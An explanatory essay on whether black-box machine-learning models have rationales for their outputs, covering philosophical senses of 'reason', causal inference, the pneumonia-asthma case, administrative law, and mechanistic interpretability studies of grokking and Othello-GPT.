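# Do black-box learning models have a rationale for their outputs?

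## What a black-box learner is and what "rationale" can mean

A black-box model is a computer model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps them secret. Most such models now come from machine learning, in which a program fits a formula to examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Organisations use them to estimate credit scores, insurance risks and patients' health. People affected by an output often want to know the reason for it, and philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether there is one.

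People disagree partly about what goes on inside a trained model and partly about what "rationale" means. It can mean the cause of an output, the reason somebody acted on, a reason the output is a good one, or the purpose behind the model's design. What happens inside a model and what would justify using its output are therefore separate questions. An engineer might discover exactly what happened inside a model and still not know whether to rely on it, and a hospital might have good grounds for relying on a model whose workings nobody understands.

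### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. Suppose a bank wants one that sorts loan applicants by their risk of default, and has records of past borrowers: their debts, their missed payments, their incomes and whether they defaulted. The bank's engineer picks a formula. It multiplies each of the three figures by a number called a weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

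p = σ(w₁ × debt + w₂ × missed payments + w₃ × income + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The engineer enters each figure as the number of standard deviations it is from the average among borrowers, so an average income counts as 0. Every weight starts at zero, so the formula at first gives everyone a probability of 0.5.

The program then trains on the records. For example, one borrower had debts and missed payments one standard deviation above average and income one standard deviation below, and defaulted. The right answer was 1 and the formula gave 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. The program uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to shrink that error. One step of size 1 changes the weights on debt and missed payments to 0.25, the weight on income to −0.25 and the constant to 0.25. The formula now gives this borrower 0.73, and the error drops to about 0.07. The program repeats this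 over thousands of records, usually in smaller steps, until the error stops falling.

By the end of training, the model counts debt against an applicant, though nobody has written down why it should. The engineer chose the records, the formula and the measure of error, and the training procedure calculated the weight on debt from these. That weight reflects a correlation between debt and default in the old records, which does not by itself show what would happen to defaults if someone changed the debts. If the records had come from a town where heavily indebted people repaid more often, the same procedure would have produced a weight of the opposite sign without flagging it as odd.

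### Complexity and secrecy

The bank's classifier is not a black box to the engineer, who can read all four numbers. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) counts linear formulas like this one, decision trees and if-then rules among the few kinds of model that researchers generally accept as readable. A neural network learns in much the same way, but it passes the figures through many layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step in between. It may have millions of weights, and none of them applies to debt alone. An engineer can print every weight and still be unable to follow how a given file led to a given score.

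A model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Guidotti and colleagues' survey describes COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, as a "proprietary secret" of its maker, Northpointe. A secret model could be as simple as a five-question decision tree that its owner understands fully. Disclosure would let outsiders understand it too, but would not help with a neural network whose weights are already public. The survey also cites a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had credit scores at least fifty points apart across the three large American credit bureaus. Without access to the scoring systems, an outsider can hardly tell whether the gap reflects an undisclosed bias or arbitrariness.

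Neither obstacle explains the missing "why", though. The bank's formula is short and open, so the engineer can see that debt counts and by how much, but the formula doesn't include a reason why debt should matter.

### Four senses applied to one refused loan

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) discuss Steve, whom a black-box model refuses a loan. The bank's small formula, with invented figures, can stand in for that model because its arithmetic is easier to follow and the questions about reasons are the same. Suppose training produced weights of 1 on debt, 0.8 on missed payments and −0.6 on income, with a constant of zero, and the bank refuses anyone whose weighted sum reaches 1. Steve's debts and missed payments are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, and his income is one standard deviation above. His sum is 1.5 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 2.1, so the bank turns him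 down.

Steve might want to know what inside the system caused the decision. An engineer can find out with an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside to see what changes. If the engineer replaces Steve's debt figure with the average and runs the formula again, the sum falls to 0.6 and the loan is approved, so his debt made a difference to the output. This result is only about the formula, and does not show that Steve would repay more reliably if somebody cleared his debts.

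A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent acted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His believing this explains the killing, but his motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, which is not a fact. Most accounts require the agent at least to believe the consideration, and an influential view adds that the agent must take it to count in favour of the act. A loan officer who read Steve's file and thought "he owes too much already" had a motivating reason. An officer who only checked the score also had one, namely that the score was over the line. Whether the formula has one depends on whether it can believe anything, and hardly anybody would claim that a formula with three weights and a constant can.

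Philosophers disagree about how close motives are to causes. Babic and colleagues treat motivating reasons as causal, though they add that their argument doesn't depend on this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a minority now support the related view that such reasons are the agent's mental states, since Othello deliberates about Desdemona and not about his beliefs. This disagreement matters for machines because someone who traced every step from Steve's file to the refusal could claim to have found the motive if motives are simply causes, but otherwise even a complete trace might not contain one.

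A normative reason, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, is "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action, whether or not anyone acted on it. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, and other facts can outweigh them. Steve's good income is a reason to lend to him, and the fact that a borrower with his debts would probably fall into arrears is a reason to refuse. Neither consideration depends on what the bank's computer did. The encyclopedia's example is a finance minister who brings in a sugar tax. If she does it because the tax will reduce child obesity, that is both her motive and a good reason for the tax. If she does it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that motive gives her, as minister, no good reason for it.

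The cause of an output can likewise fail to provide a normative reason for it. In the 1970s and 1980s, a London medical school used a program to screen applicants. Guidotti and colleagues recount that the program inferred sex and ethnicity from surnames and places of birth, which lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities. Investigators could identify what drove the scores, but this didn't give them a normative reason for scoring people that way.

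Another possible rationale is the designer's reason for building the system as it is. The bank may have chosen to predict default because defaults cost it money, and included missed payments because its lending staff had long watched for them. These are real reasons held by identifiable people. They explain the choice of inputs, target and cut-off, but not the figure of 0.8 in Steve's case, because no one chose that figure or had Steve in mind.

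All four can differ for a single refusal. Suppose the formula had used Steve's postcode, and the postcode had decided the result. The cause would be the postcode, the officer's motive would be the score, the engineer's reason for including postcodes would be that they reduced the error, and there might be no good reason to refuse him.

### Rationales as parts of the input

Machine-learning researchers also use the word in a narrower, technical way. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, define a rationale as a short piece of the input text that is enough, alone, to produce nearly the same prediction as the whole. Their system has two parts. A generator marks each word of a text to keep or drop, and an encoder predicts the answer from the kept words only. Training adjusts both together to minimise

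‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ|zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where x is the text, y the right answer and z the string of keep-or-drop marks. The first term is the squared error of a prediction from the kept words. The next charges for every word kept, and the last for every switch between keeping and dropping, so that the selection comes out as phrases and not scattered words. Nobody shows the system a correct rationale during training.

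The researchers tested the method on beer reviews. For a high rating of a beer's look, the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" would be the rationale. In roughly a thousand reviews that people had labelled sentence by sentence, about 96% of the words selected for appearance were in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a network that used attention weights and 38% for a simpler classifier. That is a good score for finding the right part of the text, but it does not measure whether the selected words support the rating.

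Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, extended the idea to any trained model. For a model that makes a decision whenever its output f(x) reaches a threshold τ, they look for a minimal set S of input features for which f(x_S) ≥ τ. The input x_S keeps the features in S and replaces the others with a stand-in for missing information, usually the average value. Their procedure masks features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the output least, and then restores the most recently masked features until the output reaches the threshold again. It sets that group aside and searches the remaining features for another. In one beer review, it found three separate groups of words, each sufficient for a positive verdict on aroma. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) still lists sufficiency among the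 criteria for a sensible rationale.

Steve's refusal shows that this sense of "rationale" is easy to satisfy. With everything else at the average, his debts alone give a sum of 1.5 and his missed payments alone give 1.2. Both exceed 1, so the refusal has two rationales, "debt" and "missed payments", and neither includes his income. But if his real income is considered along with his debts, and his missed payments stay at the average, the sum is 0.9 and he would have got the loan. A sufficient subset is therefore sufficient only when the other features are set to artificial values, and it can leave out a feature that favoured the opposite outcome.

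A subset is therefore not a full causal account, and Carter and colleagues do not claim that it is. Their rationales identify the information a model uses and are not meant to summarise its operations. A subset also does not require an agent who acted on it, a fact that favours the decision or a designer with a purpose, so a postcode could pass the test.

### Where the demand for reasons came from

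People asked machines to give reasons before banks used neural networks. The request became prominent with expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to specialist problems and were not opaque in the modern sense. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating infections, could list the rules it had used to reach a conclusion.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, argued that this was not enough. He worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recommended doses of a heart drug whose helpful and poisonous doses are close. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked Swartout questions about it. One asked why it proposed temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

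The program's explanations were translations of its code into English. A user could read that it set a reduction factor to 0.75 when the patient's blood calcium was above 10. A user who typed "why?" when the program requested the calcium level got back a list of goals: begin therapy, check sensitivities, check sensitivity due to calcium. These explanations left out the medical reason for the rule. High calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacing, and the two together can bring on a dangerous rhythm. The programmer needed to know this to write the rule, but the computer could run it without that knowledge. Swartout compared the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Two years earlier, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he had observed that the justifying knowledge is needed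 only while someone is writing the program.

His remedy was to have a second program write the advisor from two explicit bodies of knowledge, one of medical facts about what causes what and one of principles of treatment, and record how it combined them. When a user asked why the new advisor asked for the calcium level, it could cite the danger to the heart. But this worked because people had already put the medical facts into the system. A programmer had written each rule of the old advisor and could, in principle, supply the missing reason, whereas the weight of 0.8 on Steve's missed payments comes only from a fit to old records.

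By 1983, it was clear from programs whose every rule a person could read that a visible trace is not a justification. If engineers could inspect everything inside a neural network, its users might still be in roughly the same position as MYCIN's users, unless the engineers found something like the medical knowledge that was missing from MYCIN's rules.

There are four main positions today. Critics hold that a black-box learner has no reasons to report, because it contains only correlations drawn from its data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out a trained network's computations from its weights and internal activity, reply that opaque models contain structure that people can find and use. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others want high-stakes decisions to rest on models that people can interpret from the start, rather than on explanations that methods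 such as LIME and SHAP construct afterwards. Babic and colleagues argue that a decision needs normative reasons more than an account of its inner causes, and that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if they cannot readily understand it.

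## The case that black-box learners have no rationale

Critics of black-box learners draw on the theory of causation, on engineering and on administrative law. No single critic makes the whole argument, but its strongest form is roughly as follows.

1. A black-box learner gets its weights by fitting associations between variables in past records.
2. A system that has learned only from associations can compute only associations.
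3. Associations do not in general settle what would happen if somebody acted differently, and whether there is a good (normative) reason for an action depends largely on that.
4. Decisions in unfamiliar situations call for expectations about how the world works, which associations do not supply.
5. An agent has a motivating reason for an output only if it takes some consideration to count in favour of it, and computing an association is not doing that.
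6. A black-box learner therefore has no motivating reason for its outputs, and an output alone gives nobody a normative reason to act on it.

The third premise comes from causal theory, the fourth from engineering, and the fifth from law and philosophy. Critics tend not to state the second premise, but the argument needs it to move from a claim about where a model's knowledge came from to a claim about what the model does.

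### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level contains questions of association, such as how often pneumonia patients with asthma die. An analyst can answer these from records using conditional probabilities. The second level contains questions of intervention, such as how many of those patients would die if the hospital treated them at home. The top level contains counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient who survived in intensive care would have died at home. According to *Measuring Causality* (2019), Pearl holds that machine-learning algorithms still work by association, and that machines need causal reasoning to make decisions as people do.

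The notation makes the difference between the two lower levels exact. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody sets X to x, overriding whatever normally determines it. To calculate the second, an analyst usually starts with a graph that has an arrow from each cause to its effects, deletes every arrow pointing into X, and works out the probability of Y in the altered graph (*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025).

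Suppose that doctors send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care. The causal graph has arrows from asthma to the type of care, from asthma to death and from care to death. To find out what ordinary care would do to these patients, the analyst deletes the arrow from asthma to care, because doctors would no longer be choosing the treatment based on the patient's history. The records don't contain the graph, and several different graphs can fit them, so somebody has to supply it from knowledge of the hospital. Answering counterfactual questions also requires detailed knowledge of the mechanisms that connect the variables. A model that can answer them can also answer questions on the lower levels, as *Intelligent Computing* (2022) notes, but the reverse does not hold.

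Observational records can still help answer causal questions under Pearl's levels. With the right graph and enough variety in the cases, an analyst can often calculate the effect of an intervention without experimental data. But the result depends partly on these extra assumptions, and a standard learning procedure has no step that supplies them.

### The pneumonia case

A medical project from the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), shows what can go wrong. It tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived.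 Logistic regression, the kind of formula the bank used for Steve, scored 0.77. On another dataset the gap was only about 0.02.

The team was also testing a rule-based learner, which was less accurate than the networks but produced rules people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the project for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team took this rule to the doctors at its next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

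Because the rule-based system had learned the asthma rule, the researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned it too. The 2015 paper says that they "certainly" had, whereas Caruana (2017) says "probably" in *Transparent ML*, a set of slides. The inference was sensible, since the pattern was real and the networks were better at finding patterns, but nobody found the rule in the networks themselves.

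The team could have fixed the asthma problem by retraining the networks without asthmatics, removing the asthma variable or changing the recorded outcomes for asthmatic patients. It rejected the networks because it couldn't tell which other patterns of this kind they had picked up. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, and a network would recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

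Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. It reproduced the asthma pattern and showed two others that nobody in the original study had noticed, lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

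An invented example shows why such a model can predict correctly and still lead to a bad decision. A hospital has records of 2,000 pneumonia patients, half of them with asthma. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every patient received ordinary care.

| Group | Care received | Deaths per 1,000 | Deaths per 1,000 under ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Intensive | 50 | 200 |
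| No asthma | Ordinary | 110 | 110 |

A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and 11% for the others. If another thousand asthmatics arrive and the doctors treat them as before, about 50 will die. But if the hospital starts admitting only patients whose predicted risk is above 8%, it will send the asthmatics home. If care at home is no better than ordinary hospital care, at least 200 of them will die. The model estimated P(death | asthma), which is 0.05, but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)), which is 0.20.

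More records of the same kind would not have prevented this. Every asthmatic in the data received intensive care, so the records would look the same whether 20% or 3% of asthmatics would die in ordinary care. If the rate were 3%, moving them out of intensive care would save 20 lives per thousand. No learning procedure could determine the rate from these records alone. It has to come from another source, such as a trial or the doctors' knowledge of the disease.

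Even a trial that established the 20% would leave open the counterfactual question of whether an asthmatic who survived intensive care would have died in ordinary care. Perhaps the 50 patients who die in intensive care are all among the 200 who would die in ordinary care. Intensive care then saves 150 of the 950 survivors, or about 16%. Or perhaps none of the 50 would have died in ordinary care, because something in the intensive treatment killed them. Intensive care then saves 200 of the 950, or about 21%. Both possibilities produce the same death rates, so comparing death rates could not settle which is true.

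Whether a prediction is a good reason to act therefore depends on the act. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) says the original pneumonia model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it. A health insurer wants to know what share of asthmatics with pneumonia will die under the care they normally get, and 5% is the right answer.

The case is weaker evidence against black boxes in particular, because the rule-based learner, the logistic regression and the newer readable model all learned the misleading pattern that the networks were presumed to have learned. Caruana and colleagues warn readers not to interpret their readable models causally, because the models are "still based on correlation" and adding or removing other variables would change some of their curves. A logistic regression relies on association as much as a network does, yet a person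 can read it in a minute. This is evidence against a claim in *Intelligent Computing* that machine learning's reliance on association makes AI hard to interpret. The team noticed that something was odd because they could read the models, but they needed outside medical knowledge to explain it.

### Bottom-up and top-down reasoning

The engineering argument concerns how a system handles incomplete information. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) draws on a distinction from cognitive science between bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensory input, and top-down reasoning, in which expectations shape what a person perceives. A driver on a snowy road sees patches of a lane marking (bottom-up) and infers where the rest of the line must be (top-down). In Cummings's view, machine learning can do only the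 bottom-up part.

Her account of computer vision explains why. An algorithm typically breaks an image into edges, the places where light areas meet dark ones, and learns from tens of thousands of examples which arrangements of edges go with which label. The algorithm has clusters of lines where a person sees a tiger. When snow covers part of a lane marking or a branch hides part of a road sign, the edges no longer match the learned arrangement and recognition can fail. Small changes that people would ignore can have the same effect. Cummings cites an experiment in which four black and white stickers made an algorithm classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

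To show where this matters, Cummings extends a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen into four levels of reasoning, each suited to more uncertainty than the one before:

- Skill covers automatic actions, such as keeping a car between two lines.
- Rules cover stored procedures, such as slowing down and halting at a stop sign.
- Knowledge lets a driver work out that a half-hidden sign is a stop sign, using a mental model built up over time.
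- Expertise is the judgement a driver needs when several signs contradict one another and no rule applies.

Cummings grants that learned systems do well at the level of skill when their sensors are reliable, which is why automated lane-keeping is now standard on many cars. But she thinks they lack the context and the sense of causality that the upper levels require. Engineers usually respond to a failure by collecting more examples of it, but she doubts that this can go on indefinitely, since each new sensor and each new condition requires more data. She also does not expect combining learned networks with hand-written rules to solve the problem, because neither can handle significant uncertainty.

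Some of her examples support this better than others. In November 2017, a tractor-trailer driver in Las Vegas backed up slowly to get more room, expecting the driverless shuttle behind him to back up too. The shuttle stayed where it was, and they collided. Cummings points out that a human driver would have understood the need to negotiate, but she also reports that the shuttle had no rule for this situation and could not drive in reverse. The collision shows that the shuttle's designers had not foreseen such an encounter, but it is hard to conclude much from it about what a learned system could do if it were able to reverse. The stickers are better evidence, because the sign was in plain view and the learned system misclassified it.

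In 2025, Cummings extended the argument to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*. She concedes that conventional automation and older forms of machine learning have made drones highly reliable at skills and rules. But she argues that drones still lack knowledge and expertise, and that generative models would make matters worse because they sometimes fabricate their answers. She cites studies in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, succeeded in about 12% of planning attempts without substantial human help. In a test of route planning, it succeeded 10.3% of the time, rising to 14.7% when researchers tried to help it visualise a grid. Cummings relied on GPT-4 because it was the most recent language model with many published studies of its reasoning. However, it dates from 2023, so the figures are little evidence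 of how well the models that have replaced it perform.

Using her argument to show that learners have no rationale raises a further difficulty. A failure in an unfamiliar situation shows that a system's competence is narrow, but not how the system arrived at its answers in familiar ones. A new driver who is baffled by contradictory road signs may still have had a good reason for stopping at the previous red light. A failure is evidence that a model merely matches patterns only if a model that reasoned would probably have coped, and that has to be argued separately for each failure.

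### Reasons that somebody considered

When a public agency refuses somebody a benefit or a licence, the person can often demand to know why. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), argue that the law requires the decision-maker's motivating reasons. They cite the United States Supreme Court's 2019 review of the Secretary of Commerce's decision to put a citizenship question back into the 2020 census. On their reading, the court asked which reasons the Secretary had acted on, not whether good reasons for the question existed. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", which courts and the public can scrutinise.

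Some scholars reply that people are black boxes too, since nobody can trace a decision through an official's brain. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept this about brains but think it is irrelevant. A description of neurons might give the cause of a decision, but it could not count in favour of the decision, because it would be about the official's head and not about citizens or census data. Courts instead ask which considerations moved the official, and people can usually answer. Officials sometimes lie or deceive themselves, but courts can test their answers, including through a closer inquiry where there are strong signs of bad faith.

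Information about a model's design does not provide a rationale for its output either. Sarid and Ben-Zvi imagine an official who turns down a claim for benefits and, instead of explaining why, tells the claimant only how she came to be appointed, under which laws, and what she does to avoid bias. All of it may be true and reassuring, but the claimant still doesn't know why she refused him. Someone who learns what data and what type of network produced a risk score is in much the same position. It is as if Steve asked why the bank refused him a loan and the bank gave him its design reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think such an answer fails to treat the person as a rational agent, who is owed an account of why the state used its power against him in particular.

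Their conclusion is more modest than the claim that black-box learners have no rationale. They regard the missing reasons as a drawback that accurate predictions may often outweigh, and they exempt systems that people can interpret or whose outputs they can check, such as face recognition. They write that inscrutable algorithms "do not reveal their motivating reasons at all", but this concerns people's access to reasons and leaves open whether any exist. At one point they even refer to reasons for a prediction that the algorithm supplies but the agency cannot explain. To conclude that no motivating reason exists, a critic also needs the philosophers' point that having a motive requires having beliefs.

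Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, comes closer to the stronger claim. He thinks a programmer may be unable to give any intuitive rationale for a learned result, because the model may rest on correlations that conflict with people's sense of what is relevant. In his hypothetical example, an algorithm links accidents among long-haul truck drivers to their credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse, and an agency starts granting licences on that basis. American courts can strike down an agency's rule as "arbitrary and capricious", and Bell expects them to strike down this one unless the agency can show an intuitive or causal connection. Many safe drivers would lose their licences over facts that seem to have nothing to do with driving, and others would work on their credit scores instead of their driving.

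Bell also argues that using learned models to decide cases conflicts with the principle that agencies must apply the standards they announce. In *Allentown Mack* (1998), a company had refused to bargain with a union, claiming a "reasonable doubt" about the union's majority. The National Labor Relations Board's announced standard was reasonable doubt, but in practice the Board made employers prove that the union had lost its majority. The Supreme Court held that this breached basic principles of adjudication. Bell argues that an agency does something similar whenever it uses a learned model to decide cases, because the model creates a hidden standard that differs from the announced one and applies it consistently.

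Using general rates to judge past events raises a separate problem. Bell notes that if someone's screensaver is blue 90% of the time, that rate is a good basis for predicting its colour tomorrow. But it would be odd to rely on it to decide whether the screen was blue at 9:33 last night, when a witness was looking at it. The rate is evidence about that occasion, but it can't show that the occasion was one of the exceptions.

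But the law does accept some decisions based on correlations. In 1960, the Federal Aviation Administration barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Bell uses this to show how crude rules can be, since many pilots over 60 were at lower risk than many younger ones. The rule grounded healthy pilots because of a correlation, much as the imagined licensing scheme would ban safe truck drivers. But everyone can see why a pilot's risk of a heart attack matters. Bell therefore objects to correlations that nobody can connect to the purpose of the decision. If researchers found a causal link between one of the odd variables and dangerous driving, this part of his objection would disappear, although he would still object to judging people by inherited traits.

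The law sometimes requires a justification to match what went on in the decision-maker's mind, but neither paper shows that it must match in other settings. Babic and colleagues' reply starts from that point.

### From learning correlations to computing them

"Correlation" describes the evidence a model learned from, while "reasoning" describes a process. The argument depends on the premise that a system trained only on associations can compute only associations, and that premise is false as a general claim.

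Arithmetic provides a simple counterexample. There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose a program trains on 7,000 of them, and its data contain only the pairs of numbers and their answers, with nothing about carrying digits. Training could produce a table of the 7,000 answers, or a procedure that adds the units, carries if necessary and then adds the tens. Both fit the training data perfectly. The table has no entries for the remaining 3,000 sums, but the procedure gets them all right. An observer who knows only what the program trained on can't tell which of the two it contains. To find out, somebody has to test it on new sums or look inside it, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability report finding learned procedures in real networks.

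A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. Training reduces the error on the records, so it does not favour a causally sound procedure over a misleading association that predicts the records equally well. A model may well learn such an association, as some models for medical images have done with irrelevant marks on the scans. Engineers therefore have good reason to suspect that a given model has learned only associations, but they could be wrong.

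The premise that training data contain only associations is also questionable. Some learning programs record the results of their own actions, and some datasets come from randomised trials, so both provide data about interventions. Language models train on text that states causal knowledge, such as doctors' explanations of why asthmatics with pneumonia need intensive care, although it remains to be shown that the models can use this knowledge rather than repeat it. Pearl's levels limit what a learner can conclude only when it relies on passive observation without further assumptions. This limit usually applies to hospital models because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care to get better data.

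The critics' case against acting on the pneumonia predictions holds without the faulty premise. The networks were trained to predict deaths that hospitals had recorded under existing care. However sophisticated their inner workings may have been, their output estimated the risk under that care, so a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have made the same mistake.

The claim about motivating reasons doesn't depend on the premise either. A pocket calculator carries digits correctly, but nobody thinks it takes anything to count in favour of its answer. Likewise, finding a procedure inside a network would not show that the network had a motive. But by this standard the bank's four-number formula and MYCIN's hand-written rules, which are both readable, have no motivating reasons either, so the lack of a motive cannot be what makes a black box worse than they are.

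Relying on correlations doesn't set black boxes apart either, since the readable pneumonia models also relied on them. The objection specific to black boxes decided the matter in the 1990s: the researchers could find and correct the asthma pattern in a model they could read, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

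## The case that opaque models contain usable structure

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a network has learned besides associations. They claim, contrary to the critics, that a network trained only on associations can learn a procedure that also works on cases outside its training data. They also claim that people can find such a procedure, check it, and use it to predict or change what the network does. Their best evidence comes from tiny networks that do arithmetic, and the evidence is patchier for larger models.

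### Addition on a circle

The adding program imagined earlier could have contained either a table of answers or a procedure. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a real network on a similar task, modular addition, and worked out which it contained. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Their numbers wrapped around at 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of these pairs with their answers. It was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind today's language models.

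The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the other pairs, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking". To explain it, the team examined the network's weights and its activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input.

According to their analysis, the network turns each number into an angle. A modulus of 7 shows how this works. Seven equally spaced positions go around a circle, and the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where w = 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. To add 3 and 5, the procedure starts with the cosine and sine of each angle:

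cos(3w) ≈ −0.901, sin(3w) ≈ 0.434
cos(5w) ≈ −0.223, sin(5w) ≈ −0.975

Two trigonometric identities then combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) ≈ 0.623
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) ≈ 0.782

These are the coordinates of the point at 51.4 degrees, which is the position of the number 1. In the last step, the procedure scores each possible answer *c* by how closely its angle matches this point:

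cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The answer 1 scores highest because 3 + 5 − 1 is 7, a full turn of the circle, and the cosine of a full turn is 1.

With a single frequency and 113 positions on the circle, the right answer would score only about 0.0015 more than its immediate neighbours. The network widens this gap by going around the circle at several frequencies, or speeds, and adding up the scores. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies, at 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic angle. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score about −2.

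The team tested this account in the network. A weighted sum of the cosine terms at those five frequencies reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five terms from the scores sharply increased the error. When the team kept only those five, the error fell by 70%, so the rest had been mostly noise. They also deleted the ten directions in the activations that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, and the network then did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

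This is a counterexample to the premise that a system trained only on associations can compute only associations. Fitting the training pairs was not enough to produce the procedure, because the memorised answers already fitted them. Training also included a penalty on large weights, and the procedure needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Networks trained without this or a similar penalty never switched from memorised answers to the procedure. When the penalty was used, the procedure began to form after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs noticeably improved, so someone who tested only the network's answers at that stage would have concluded that it contained just a table of memorised answers.

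Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the network was tiny, did a single task, and took a great deal of manual work to analyze. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) has since reported the same trigonometric identities in a model that adds numbers shown as images.

### Reading information and showing that a network uses it

Researchers can rarely work out the whole computation of a larger model, so they look for particular pieces of information in it. Their usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that they train to read some fact from a network's activations. If a probe could tell from the activations of a hospital's neural network whether a patient had asthma, those activations would contain that information, but the predicted risk might not depend on it. A powerful probe can also piece the fact together itself from raw inputs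 that any network would pass along.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations until the probe gives a different reading, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes to match.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs. The model was not given the board, the rules or any information about which squares are next to each other. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

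The model could not have achieved this result by memorising games. When the team trained it without any game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong on a copy of the model with random weights, so the low error rate depended on the model's training, not just on the probe. For the intervention, they altered the activations until the probe's output changed for a single square, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They ran 2,000 of these tests, half of them with an altered board that could never occur in a legal game.

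| Altered board | Average errors if predictions had stayed the same | Average errors after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

An error here is a legal move the model missed or an illegal move it predicted. The results on the impossible boards are the more impressive half, because no training game could have associated those boards with any move.

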